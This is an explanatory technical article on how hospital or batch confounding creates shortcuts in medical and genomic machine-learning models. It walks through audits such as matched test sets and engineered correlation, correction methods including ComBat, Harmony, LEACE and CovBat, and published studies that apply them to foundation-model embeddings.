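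A model's mistakes can indicate what it relies on. De Jong and colleagues used 2,000 tissue patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Their classifier gave each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours in the embedding. This let them trace each error to the neighbours that led to it and check which centres those neighbours came from.

This check covered only breast and colon cancer, the two types with patches from all five centres. If centre had no influence, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for all ten foundation models tested. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre. These neighbours show a different cancer from the misclassified patch, so they can't come from the same patient's tumour, and they mainly share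 the centre with it.

The method suits nearest-neighbour classifiers best. For other models, an auditor can count errors by site and label. In the running example, a model that diagnosed purely by hospital would misdiagnose only the healthy people at A and the diseased people at B. A weaker form of this pattern suggests the model relies partly on the hospital, though it could also arise if B's patients have milder disease.

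### Matching the test patients

An auditor can also leave the model unchanged and choose test patients so that site no longer predicts the label. With the same two hospitals, this means testing on 100 diseased and 100 healthy people from each. Accuracy would fall from 83.3% to 50% for a model that used only the hospital, but would stay at 83.3% for a model that was right that often in every combination of hospital and disease status.

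Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, did this with many variables at once. They trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 3% showed a fracture. For testing, they paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with the most similar one that did not, using progressively longer lists of characteristics:

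| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also on body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also on scanner, department, urgency of the order and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model did no better than chance (the 95% confidence interval for its AUC was 0.46 to 0.58). Matching only on age and sex, as many studies do, would not have revealed the problem. Hospital variables without any image predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model.

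The result is striking, but the model was weak. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels, passed them through a network trained on everyday photographs, and kept only the first ten principal components of its output. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of these components. Only 572 training images showed a fracture. The model therefore had plenty of information about the scanner and probably little about fine cracks in bone.

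They repeated the test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had trained on Australian data. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model had about twice as much training data, with fractures in 12% of the X-rays, and it first cropped each image to the hip joint at high resolution. However, fewer variables were available for matching, so the test was easier to pass.

Matching can only balance variables that were recorded. It can also make fractures harder to detect, because a patient without a fracture who has fallen, is in pain and needs an urgent X-ray may have other injuries or worn joints that look more like a fracture than a typical healthy hip does. A moderate drop in performance could therefore come from harder cases, but a drop to 0.52 suggests that the model barely detects fractures themselves.

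### Engineered correlation

A matched test set shows whether a trained model relies on site. To see how the training data created that reliance, the auditor can use PathoROB's design, which is to train several models on data with different values of Cramér's V between site and label, then test them all on data where V is 0.

In the running example, the auditor first sets aside 40 patients from each combination of hospital and diagnosis. These 160 patients are the test set. The rest are enough for four training sets of 240:

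| V in training | A, diseased | A, healthy | B, diseased | B, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 2/3 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Every training set has 120 patients from each hospital and 120 with the disease, so only the association between hospital and disease, measured by V, changes. Drawing each set several times shows how much the results vary by chance. Suppose accuracy is 80% after training at V = 0, 68% at V = 2/3 and 50% at V = 1. The original data have a V of 0.67, so the confounding lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points at this training size. If accuracy instead hardly changes as V increases, the training method is robust to this shortcut, at least with these two hospitals.

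Testing at V = 0 makes the result easy to interpret because the hospital doesn't help predict disease there, so a model that relies on it entirely scores 50%. Some of the drop may have another cause. At V = 1 the training data include no diseased patients from B, so the model may fail to recognise the disease in B's images. That would produce missed cases at B, but it wouldn't explain healthy people at A being called diseased, so the auditor should look at errors in each group.

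Zech and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, the preprint of their study, gives the results:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | V | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
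|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.18 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.18 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.22 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates grew, the score on new X-rays from those hospitals rose and the score on X-rays from Indiana fell. V never exceeds 0.22 because pneumonia is rare in these sets, but even at that value, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76.

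The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals extend roughly 0.09 either way. The Indiana X-rays also introduced new machines and patients into the comparison. A balanced test set from the original two hospitals would have avoided both problems.

### When a model may use the site

Diseases are more common at some hospitals than at others, and a good doctor takes that into account. Suppose diseased patients are four times as likely as healthy ones to produce a particular image. At hospital A, where five patients have the disease for every one who doesn't, the odds that the patient has it become 5 × 4 = 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. At hospital B, where the ratio is one to five, they become 0.8 to 1, or 44%. Both answers are correct if the hospitals' patients really have the disease at those rates.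 But if the rates differ only because researchers collected 500 diseased patients from A and 100 from B, they describe the data set and can't be used to estimate the next patient's risk.

Even when disease rates really do differ between sites, it is risky for a model to infer them from the look of an image. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department used Fujifilm machines and the wards used Konica Minolta ones. Pneumonia appeared in 32.8% of portable X-rays from the emergency department and 41.1% of those from the wards. A network could tell the two departments apart perfectly. If the emergency department bought a Konica Minolta machine, such a network could start classifying its patients as ward patients, although nothing about them had changed. It is better to train the model not to depend on site, then adjust its output using a disease rate that the hospital measures and keeps up to date.

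It also matters who uses the prediction. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully automatic system can benefit from patient and hospital information, even if nobody knows the system is using it. But a doctor who already knows the rate at hospital A will count it twice if they trust a model that includes it without their knowledge. In the example above, the odds become 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 to 1, a probability of 99% instead of 95%. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this kind of double counting by combining their image model's output with the patient's characteristics as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that received all the information together.

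Using site information is easiest to defend when the difference in disease rates is real and will persist where the model is used, the hospital is an explicit input to the calculation, and nobody adjusts for its disease rate a second time. An automatic system might meet these conditions if someone monitors the rates. Even then, a model that can't find the disease within any single hospital would not be justified, because it adds only a disease rate that the hospital could have looked up.

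## How the genomic correction methods work

An analyst can correct for site in one step or two. A one-step correction includes site in the final analysis, usually as an extra term in the equation that estimates the label effect. In a two-step correction, the analyst first estimates the site effects and subtracts them from the data, then analyzes the cleaned data as if they had all come from one site.

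Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, recommend one-step correction wherever possible, but they also explain why two-step correction became so common. Many analysis tools cannot include a site term, and some investigators would not know how to add one. Often one person processes the data and another analyses them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction*, add that it is hard to handle site consistently across every stage of a study, which may include clustering samples, testing them and then building a predictor. A separate first step can also model the site effect in more detail, including changes in spread.

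Cleaned data are even more tempting for a diagnostic model, because they can go into any model without changes to its design. The alternative, a site term in a classifier, requires a number learned for each hospital, and a new hospital doesn't have one. But the correction adjusts each sample using all the samples from its site, so the samples are no longer independent, and tests that ignore this can misstate the uncertainty.

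### Subtracting each site's average

The simplest two-step correction is mean-centring. For each feature, the analyst subtracts the site's average from every sample at that site. Suppose that, for the same 1,200 patients from hospitals A and B, the disease raises a feature by 1 unit and A's machine reads 2 units higher than B's.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Hospital average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before centring | 3 (500 people) | 2 (100 people) | 2.83 |
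| B, before centring | 1 (100 people) | 0 (500 people) | 0.17 |
| A, after centring | 0.17 | −0.83 | 0 |
| B, after centring | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0 |

Before centring, diseased people average 2.67 and healthy people 0.33, a difference of 2.33. After centring, the averages are 0.28 and −0.28, a difference of 0.56. The true difference is 1, so centring replaces a large overestimate with an underestimate. A one-step analysis compares diseased and healthy people within each hospital and recovers the true difference of 1.

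Centring takes away too much because A's average is high for two reasons: its machine reads high, and five sixths of its patients have the disease. Subtracting the average removes both. The size of the loss follows from Cramér's V. Let *d* be the true label difference, *p* the overall share of diseased people, and *p*ₛ the share at site *s*, which has *n*ₛ of the *N* samples. Centring subtracts *d* × *p*ₛ from everyone at site *s*, along with the machine's shift. Diseased people come more often from sites where *p*ₛ is high, so on average they lose more than healthy people do. The gap between the two groups' average *p*ₛ is

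sum over sites of *n*ₛ(*p*ₛ − *p*)² / (*N* × *p*(1 − *p*))

For a label with two values, this is χ² / *N*, which is V². Therefore

difference after centring = *d* × (1 − V²)

Centring leaves a fraction 1 − V² of the difference, for any number of sites. In the example, V is 2/3, so it leaves 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. At a V of 0.12, it removes less than 2% of the difference. For the mouse ENCODE samples, with a V of 0.92, it would leave only about 15% of any difference between the species.

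With more than two groups, centring can also create differences. Suppose one site measures equal numbers of healthy people and patients whose disease lowers a feature by 1, while a second site measures only healthy people. The first site's average is 0.5 lower, so after centring, its healthy people appear 0.5 higher than those at the second site, even if the machines are identical. Nygaard and colleagues show the same problem with simulated data.

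The table also shows a less obvious side effect of centring. A diseased person's reading is 0.67 higher at B than at A, and the gap is the same for healthy people. The hospitals have equal overall averages, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can still use the readings to tell the hospitals apart.

### ComBat

Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007 for studies with small batches. According to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, earlier methods were often complicated and needed more than 25 samples per batch, while most microarray studies were much smaller. Chen, Grennan and colleagues (2011) compared six correction programs in *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* and found that ComBat did best by most measures. ComBat has since spread to brain imaging, and *Progress and new challenges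 in image-based profiling* lists it among the methods for large sets of measurements taken from microscope images of cells.

ComBat uses the sum given at the start for a single measurement. For feature *g* of sample *j* at site *i*,

Y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

Here α is the feature's baseline, X holds known characteristics such as age, β holds their effects, γ and δ are the site's shift and scale, and ε is noise. The procedure has four steps.

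**1. Standardise.** Fit the equation by least squares, then put every feature on a common scale:

Z = (Y − α̂ − Xβ̂) / σ̂

The hats mark estimates. *Distributed Harmonization* explains that σ̂ comes from the variation left after the site shifts are also removed, so a large site effect does not inflate it. Z still includes the shifts.

**2. Estimate.** For each feature, the first estimate of a site's shift, γ̂, is the average of Z at that site, and the first estimate of its squared scale is the variance of Z there.

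**3. Shrink.** Pull each estimate towards a value shared by all the features at that site. ComBat treats the shifts of a site's thousands of features as draws from one normal distribution, with average γ̄ and variance τ², and estimates both from the data. Statisticians call this approach "empirical Bayes". With *n* samples from the site, the shrunken shift is

γ* = (*n*τ²γ̂ + δ²γ̄) / (*n*τ² + δ²)

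a formula that *Category-ComBat with distribution coefficient* also uses.

**4. Adjust.** Remove the shrunken shift and scale, then return the feature to its original units:

Y* = (σ̂ / δ*) × (Z − γ*) + α̂ + Xβ̂

Suppose a site has five samples, the variance of the shifts across features (τ²) is 0.2, and the noise variance (δ²) is 1. One gene has an estimated shift of 1.5, and the average shift for the site is 0.5. The shrunken shift is

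(5 × 0.2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5) / (5 × 0.2 + 1) = 2 / 2 = 1.0

If this gene has a baseline of 8 and a σ̂ of 0.5, and there are no other known characteristics, a measurement of 9 has a Z of 2. ComBat corrects the measurement to 0.5 × (2 − 1) + 8 = 8.5. Without shrinkage, the corrected value would be 8.25.

Shrinkage helps because an average of five samples is unreliable. Its error variance is 1/5 = 0.2, the same as the variance of the true shifts across genes, so the gene's own estimate and the shared average get equal weight. If the model is right, shrinking halves the estimated shift's expected squared error, from 0.2 to 0.1. With 50 samples, the same gene's shrunken shift would be 1.41, and shrinking would reduce that error by only about 9%.

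ComBat shrinks the squared scales in a similar way, using an inverse gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. If five samples give a variance of 2 and the shared distribution has an average of 1, the estimate falls between 1 and 2. The best estimate of the shift depends on the scale and vice versa, so the program updates each in turn until both stop changing. Even with shrinkage, a batch can be too small, and *AutoComBat* gives five samples per batch as the minimum.

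The method assumes that one cause, such as a weak reagent, moves many genes in similar ways. That is less plausible for an embedding. The sign of a coordinate is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a scanner to push most coordinates upward. The average shift will usually be near zero, so shrinkage will mainly make the corrections smaller.

### Choices within ComBat

The analyst decides whether X includes the label. If it doesn't, ComBat treats part of the label difference as a site shift, as centring does. With 600 patients per hospital there is hardly any shrinkage, so a true difference of 1 would again end up near 0.56. If X includes the label, ComBat estimates the site shifts by comparing people with the same diagnosis, which preserves the label difference. But step 4 then requires the label of every sample, and a new patient's label is unknown. Including the label can also make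 differences look more certain than they are.

*Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies* (Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) added two options. One corrects only the shift, which suits sites whose samples differ in spread for real reasons, for example when one batch contains cells grown in a laboratory and another contains samples from patients, who vary more.

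The second option, from Zhang and colleagues, lets the analyst name one batch as a reference. ComBat leaves that batch unchanged and adjusts each of the others to its average and spread, so a model trained on the reference batch can stay fixed when a hospital is added. In standard ComBat, by contrast, α̂ and σ̂ depend on every batch in the data set, so adding a hospital changes the corrected values of samples from the old hospitals. A model trained on the earlier values then no longer matches the new values of its own training data.

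### What ComBat leaves behind

ComBat corrects each feature separately, so it can't remove a difference in how features vary together. Suppose two features each take the values 1 and −1 equally often at both hospitals, but they are always equal at hospital A and always opposite at hospital B. Neither feature differs in mean or scale between the hospitals, so ComBat has nothing to correct. But the product of the two features is 1 at A and −1 at B, so a network that can multiply them can identify the hospital every time. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* addresses this problem for brain measurements.

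ComBat also only partly corrects the differences it does model. Goh and Wong (2017), in *Protein complex-based analysis is resistant to the obfuscating consequences of batch effects*, simulated 100 protein data sets, each with four samples from each of two groups. They gave a fifth of the proteins a true group difference and added a batch effect to all of them, with each group split evenly between two batches. Correcting with ComBat only partly restored a standard test's ability to find the right proteins. The test found more of them, but it also tended to produce more false positives. Each data set had very few samples, but the design was balanced, so confounding can't explain the result.

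### What single-cell methods add

In single-cell data, the mixture of cell types often differs between batches. One blood sample may contain mostly T cells and another mostly B cells, two kinds of immune cell. The difference between the batches' averages then partly reflects cell type, and a method that subtracts it will overcorrect. The formula for centring applies here too, with cell type in place of diagnosis, but cell type is usually unknown at this stage because researchers identify it by clustering the merged data. The methods below are therefore designed to compare cells of the same type without labels.

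**Mutual nearest neighbours** (MNN) pairs a cell in batch 1 with a cell in batch 2 if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in the opposite batch. Paired cells are probably the same type, so the differences between them estimate the batch effect. The method averages these differences into a correction and uses it to align one batch with the other. Cells of a type found in only one batch should form few pairs and have little influence on the correction.

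**Harmony** works on principal components. It sorts cells into many small clusters, allowing a cell to belong partly to several, and applies a linear correction within each cluster. In effect, it centres the data within groups of similar cells, which preserves most of the difference between groups.

**Variational autoencoders**, such as the one in the program scVI, are neural networks that compress each cell's measurements into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the measurements from that list. The network also receives the cell's batch label during reconstruction, so the list does not need to carry information about the batch. Because the network is nonlinear, it can model batch effects that are not simple shifts.

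All these methods can merge distinct cell types. Suppose batch 1 contains only one type and batch 2 only another. The closest two cells across the batches are always each other's nearest neighbours, so MNN will still find pairs, and it will treat the difference between the types as a batch effect. Harmony and scVI can't distinguish cell-type differences from batch effects in this case either. The equivalent in a diagnostic data set would be a rare tumour that only one hospital treats. A correction that moves its images onto the nearest common tumour would improve every measure of mixing, even though it removes a real difference.

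*Characterizing and mitigating protocol-dependent gene expression bias*, a recent comparison of several methods on cells sequenced with two protocols, illustrates why good mixing is hard to interpret. ComBat and two versions of MNN consistently brought matched measurements closer together. Only scVI and the faster version of MNN fully mixed the batches in the data set where cell-type composition differed most between the protocols, but complete mixing could be a mistake when composition differs that much.

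### Do the methods leave good data alone?

A sound correction should change very little when there is nothing to correct. When Oytam and colleagues tested ComBat, however, it removed 48% of the variance from the data set with the clearest batch effect and 49% from one with little sign of any. Their own method, Harman, adjusts each principal component only until the risk of removing biology reaches a limit that the user sets. With a limit of 5%, it removed 37% and 17%, respectively. But nobody knew how much of the variance in either data set was technical, so some of the 49% that ComBat removed may have been a real batch effect.

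Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, avoided this uncertainty by creating batches at random. They took data sets of blood, brain, heart and intestinal cells, randomly labelled half of the cells in each "batch A" and the other half "batch B", and ran eight correction methods. They repeated the random split 25 times for each data set. Because the labels reflected no real difference between the cells, any substantial change the methods made was an artefact.

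Antonsson and Melsted then clustered the cells before and after correction and compared the results with an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On one set of blood cells, ComBat scored 0.93, Harmony 0.92 and the popular program Seurat 0.82. The other five methods, which included MNN and scVI, did considerably worse. In two of the data sets, they also discarded half of the sequencing reads in one batch to measure how much serious damage to the data would change the clusters. Only ComBat and Harmony consistently changed the clusters less than discarding the reads did. With MNN, scVI and a method called LIGER, a typical cell kept none of its 30 nearest neighbours.

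The corrections also affected tests for differences between cell types. In the original blood data, 154 of 2,000 genes differed between B cells and one kind of T cell in an analysis that included batch as a term. After correction with MNN or Seurat, the number rose above 800. ComBat also raised the number in the intestinal data, where the same kind of analysis found about 200 genes before correction and about 1,900 after correction with ComBat, MNN or Seurat.

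Antonsson and Melsted recommend only Harmony. They noted that it was the only method designed to correct less where the batches already look well mixed, and its results got worse when they turned this off in its settings. They also advise using corrected data only to group the cells, then testing for differences on the original counts with batch as a term in the equation. The testing stage, where errors matter most, then corrects for batch in a single step.

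A method that did nothing would get a perfect score on this test, because the test doesn't measure how well a method removes real batch effects. Antonsson and Melsted acknowledge that other studies found newer methods better than ComBat at removing them. ComBat's good clustering scores may also be partly due to the size of the batches. With a thousand or more cells in each batch, the estimated shifts between random halves are close to zero, but in small studies they can be larger by chance.

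The same check is easy to run on a diagnostic model. The auditor randomly assigns patients from one hospital to two made-up hospitals, applies the correction and counts how many predictions change. The auditor then repeats the test with a known shift added to one group, to see whether the correction removes it.

### Erasing site from an embedding

Neural network researchers faced the same problem when they tried to remove a "concept", such as a person's gender, from an embedding so that a classifier could not use it. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess at predicting a concept if and only if every group has the same average embedding. Mean-centring each site's embeddings meets this condition for site on the data used to compute the averages.

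A linear probe's average prediction for a hospital equals its prediction for that hospital's average embedding. If all hospitals have the same average embedding, the probe's average prediction is therefore the same for each of them. For a convex training loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss over a set of predictions is never lower than the loss at their average, so replacing the probe's predictions with that shared average never increases the loss. Conversely, if the average embeddings differ, adding a small weight along the difference to a constant probe reduces the cross-entropy.

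"Beat" here means achieve a lower loss, not higher accuracy. Suppose 90% of A's images have the value 1 and 10% have −9, while 90% of B's have −1 and 10% have 9. Both averages are zero, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns to make the same prediction for every image. But the rule "positive means A" is right 90% of the time.

The simplest genomic correction subtracts the site's average from each sample and adds back the overall average. If the analyst knows every sample's site, this is the smallest edit that makes the site averages equal, and so meets the linear condition. ComBat does not quite meet it, because its shrinkage leaves part of each estimated shift in place by design. In the example with five samples, 0.5 of the estimated 1.5 stays in the data, and a linear probe could add up many such remainders.

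LEACE itself (short for "least-squares concept erasure") is for samples whose site is unknown. It applies one fixed formula to every embedding *x*:

r(*x*) = *x* − W⁺PW(*x* − average)

W rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions in which the sites' averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With *k* sites, there are at most *k* − 1 such directions.

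A two-coordinate embedding illustrates how LEACE removes a site signal. The first coordinate is 1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue. The second equals the first plus 1 at hospital A, or the first minus 1 at hospital B, and both hospitals have the same mix of tissue. Deleting the second coordinate would remove the site signal with an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with its best estimate from the first, which reduces the average squared change to 1.

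Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by erasing gender from a language model's embeddings of short biographies and then predicting each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's true professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings. Erasure stops a linear classifier from predicting gender overall, but it does not guarantee equal error rates for men and women within each profession.

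He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this problem. If site and diagnosis are associated, an embedding can have equal site averages both overall and within each diagnosis only if it contains no linear information about the diagnosis. In the two-hospital example, a score that depends only on disease must be higher on average at A, where more people are ill. To make the overall averages equal, a correction has to lower the scores of A's patients relative to B's patients with the same diagnosis, which is how centring produced the gap of 0.67.

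TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, removes the differences between hospitals within each diagnosis and lets the hospitals' overall averages differ as much as their disease rates imply. The analyst needs the diagnoses to fit it but not to apply it to a new patient. In the paper's medical example, which concerned chest tubes instead of hospitals, the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after ordinary LEACE, as the theory predicts.

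Both guarantees cover only linear probes and only the data used for fitting. On new data, as He and colleagues show, the squared error left in the averages grows with the number of coordinates and shrinks with the number of samples. A nonlinear network may still identify the site from spreads or correlations. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless somebody knows in detail how the data were generated.

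### Training against a site classifier

Adversarial training tries to remove whatever a chosen site classifier can use, including nonlinear traces. As in shortcut testing, the network has a second output that predicts the site from the same internal features as the diagnosis. Training alternates between two tasks. First, the site output learns to predict the site as well as it can from the current features. Then the shared features change to improve the diagnosis and make the site prediction worse, by minimising

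diagnosis loss − λ × site loss

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to hide the site.

The idea also works on finished embeddings. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a linear version, RLACE, as a game between a predictor and an eraser that can delete only a limited number of directions. In the biography experiment, RLACE achieved nearly complete erasure but took around 100 times as long as LEACE, which needs no repeated training.

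When a site classifier can no longer predict the site from a network's features, that is weak evidence that the site signal is gone, because the features may have changed only enough to make that classifier fail. The auditor should freeze the trained network and train several kinds of new probes on its features.

Confounding causes trouble here as well. In the two-hospital data, a site classifier given only the true diagnosis would identify the hospital correctly for 83.3% of patients, so the training would penalise the network for encoding the diagnosis correctly. A large λ would then make its diagnoses less accurate. Training the site classifier separately within each diagnosis, or first balancing the mix of diagnoses across hospitals, avoids this conflict.

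The methods differ in what they remove and in what the analyst must know, especially about a new patient:

| Method | What it needs to know | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Site term in the analysis (one step) | Site and label of every sample in the analysis | The site's shift, from the estimated label effect; the data stay unchanged |
| Mean-centring | Site of every sample, including new ones | The site's average, and with it a share V² of the difference between two label groups |
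| ComBat without labels | Site of every sample, with at least about five samples per site | Most of each feature's site shift and scale, and part of the label difference |
| ComBat with labels | Site and label of every sample, including new ones | Most of the site shift and scale found among samples with the same label |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Batch of every cell, and some cell types in common | The average difference between matched cells |
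| Harmony | Batch of every cell, and some cell types in common | Differences between batches within clusters of similar cells |
| Variational autoencoder | Batch of every cell | Whatever the network attributes to the batch, including nonlinear effects |
| LEACE | Site of the training samples; nothing about new ones | Directions in which the sites' averages differ, with any label information they carry |
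| TC-LEACE | Site and label of the training samples; nothing about new ones | Directions in which the sites' averages differ within a diagnosis |
| Adversarial training | Site and label of the training samples; nothing about new ones | Whatever the chosen site classifier can use |

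## What happens when these corrections are applied to model representations

A correction can reduce the site information in a model's embeddings, make the model more accurate at new hospitals, or make its predictions depend less on site. Each of these can happen without the others, though papers often report one as if it implied the rest. As earlier examples showed, turning the data into noise removes all site information, and a classifier can ignore site information that is easy to recover from its inputs. A correction can also improve accuracy at a new hospital by making that hospital's images look more like the training images, even if the model never relied on site.

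### ComBat on two brain-scan models

Tao and colleagues applied ComBat to the embeddings of two foundation models for functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. BrainLM takes as input the average activity in each of 424 brain regions, and SwiFT takes the full images. The scans came from three public collections on schizophrenia (FBIRN), attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD-200) and autism (ABIDE I).

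ADHD-200 has 760 scans from nine sites. Before correction, a linear classifier trained on BrainLM embeddings identified the site for 94.3% of test scans and the diagnosis for 66.7%. Three of the nine site labels refer to batches from Peking University collected with identical scanners and settings, yet one of these batches still formed a distinct cluster.

The table shows how often two kinds of classifier identified the site before and after ComBat. The kernel classifier compares a new scan with the training scans and gives most weight to the closest ones, so it can draw curved boundaries between sites.

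| Collection and model | Share of scans from the largest site | Linear classifier | Kernel classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN, BrainLM | 19% | 56.7% → 15.5% | 50.5% → 53.6% |
| FBIRN, SwiFT | 19% | 49.5% → 13.4% | 44.3% → 21.7% |
| ADHD-200, BrainLM | 28% | 94.3% → 28.5% | 89.9% → 64.0% |
| ADHD-200, SwiFT | 28% | 89.5% → 25.4% | 85.1% → 52.2% |
| ABIDE I, BrainLM | 17% | 70.9% → 18.8% | 60.8% → 67.0% |
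| ABIDE I, SwiFT | 17% | 87.7% → 13.6% | 83.8% → 36.6% |

After ComBat, the linear classifier identifies the site in ADHD-200 with 28.5% accuracy, about what it would score by always naming the largest site. ComBat nearly equalises the sites' averages, which leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to use, but the kernel classifier can still use differences in how coordinates vary together. An auditor who ran only the linear classifier would therefore wrongly conclude that ComBat had worked.

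Suppose two coordinates are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 at both hospitals, but their correlation is 0.5 at hospital A and −0.5 at hospital B. Guessing A whenever the two coordinates have the same sign, and B otherwise, would be right for two thirds of scans. Tao and colleagues gave their classifiers 20 principal components. If those formed ten independent pairs like this one, multiplying the coordinates in each pair, adding the ten products, and guessing A when the sum is positive would identify the hospital 95% of the time.

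For BrainLM, the kernel classifier did slightly better after ComBat on two of the three collections. The test sets had only about 100 and 300 scans, so chance could explain the increases, but there is no sign that ComBat helped.

BrainLM's accuracy at diagnosing ADHD barely changed, from 66.7% to 65.8%, but the original score was already close to what simple guessing would achieve. Calling everyone healthy would be right for 64.2% of the scans, and guessing the more common diagnosis at each site would be right for 67.0%. The original score is therefore no evidence that the classifier had detected ADHD.

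After ComBat, SwiFT's accuracy at diagnosis with the linear classifier fell from 71.1% to 61.0%, although Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis as essentially unaffected. Two of the sites contributed 148 healthy people and no patients, so recognising those sites would have helped the classifier before the correction. ComBat may also have removed part of a real difference between patients and controls. Cramér's V between site and diagnosis is 0.42 in these data, so centring each site without using the diagnoses would remove about 18% (V²) of any such difference.

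The embeddings also seemed to carry information about brain activity, but most of it disappeared with the site signal. In ADHD-200, SwiFT's embeddings explained an average of 19.7% of the variation in connectivity (how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together) before ComBat and 0.9% afterwards. Connectivity measurements differ between scanners, so an embedding can predict them across sites just by encoding the scanner. Some of the lost information may have been real, and repeating the prediction within each site would help to show how much.

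On the schizophrenia data, the older connectivity measurements were a better starting point than BrainLM's embeddings. A linear classifier trained directly on connectivity identified the site for 32% of scans and the diagnosis for 72%. Trained on the embeddings, it identified the site for 57% and the diagnosis for 48%. Correcting the embeddings raised diagnosis accuracy to 63%, still below the 72% from connectivity.

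### Aligning correlations with CovBat

Researchers had already found this weakness of ComBat in simpler brain measurements. In 2021, *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* introduced CovBat, which also aligns how measurements vary together. It has four steps:

1. Run ComBat, then subtract each measurement's baseline and the effects of known characteristics such as age.
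2. Find the principal components of what remains, using all sites together.
3. For each leading component, shift and rescale every site's scores to match the average and variance across all sites.
4. Rebuild the measurements from the adjusted scores, and add back the baseline and the known effects.

Suppose hospitals A and B contribute equal numbers of scans, and two features each have a variance of 1 at both hospitals but a correlation of 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B. The principal components are the direction in which the features rise together and the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The variances along these directions are 1.8 and 0.2 at A, 1.2 and 0.8 at B, and 1.5 and 0.5 overall. CovBat rescales the variances at both hospitals to the overall values, which makes the correlation 0.5 at each and leaves each feature's variance at 1.

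The developers tested CovBat on the thickness of 62 regions of the cortex in 505 people from a large Alzheimer's study. A random forest trained to recognise scans from Siemens machines had an AUC of 0.89 on the original data, 0.66 after ComBat and 0.46 after CovBat. For recognising Alzheimer's disease, the AUCs were 0.74, 0.78 and 0.79 respectively. The corrections had used everyone's diagnosis, including the test half's, so leakage may explain part of that small rise.

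An AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, probably results from correcting the data before splitting them. If a correction makes two groups' averages equal over the whole data set, a group that averages slightly higher than the other in the training half must average slightly lower in the test half. The classifier then learns a difference that is reversed in the test half. This may also explain why some of the linear scores in the brain-scan table are below the largest site's share. To avoid this, an auditor can fit the correction on one set of people and measure the remaining site signal in another. CovBat's developers also tried fitting it to only part of the data and got broadly similar results.

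CovBat assumes that data from every site vary along the same directions, though by different amounts. In simulations that broke this assumption, it reduced but did not eliminate the site signal. With only 25 people per site and 48 or more features, it sometimes made the site easier to detect. This is a serious obstacle for embeddings, which often have a thousand or more coordinates. The main test also covered differences between scanner manufacturers, not between the 64 individual sites, which averaged about eight people each. In 2022, *Site effects how-to and when* identified only one main report validating the method.

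### ComBat on six pathology models

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) examines how ComBat affects a classifier's predictions. The study used six pathology foundation models to classify whole slides. The foundation model embeds each patch of a slide, and a second network, the aggregator, combines the embeddings into one prediction. The study tested two aggregators: ABMIL, which learns how much weight to give each patch and takes a weighted average, and TransMIL, which also lets the patches influence one another.

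For each of four data sets, they kept slides from two hospitals and built training sets of a fixed size, with Cramér's V between hospital and diagnosis at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. V was always 0 in the test slides. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two diagnoses, and summarised the five results as the area under the Cramér's V curve (AUCC):

AUCC = sum over neighbouring levels of V of (average of the two accuracies × distance between the levels)

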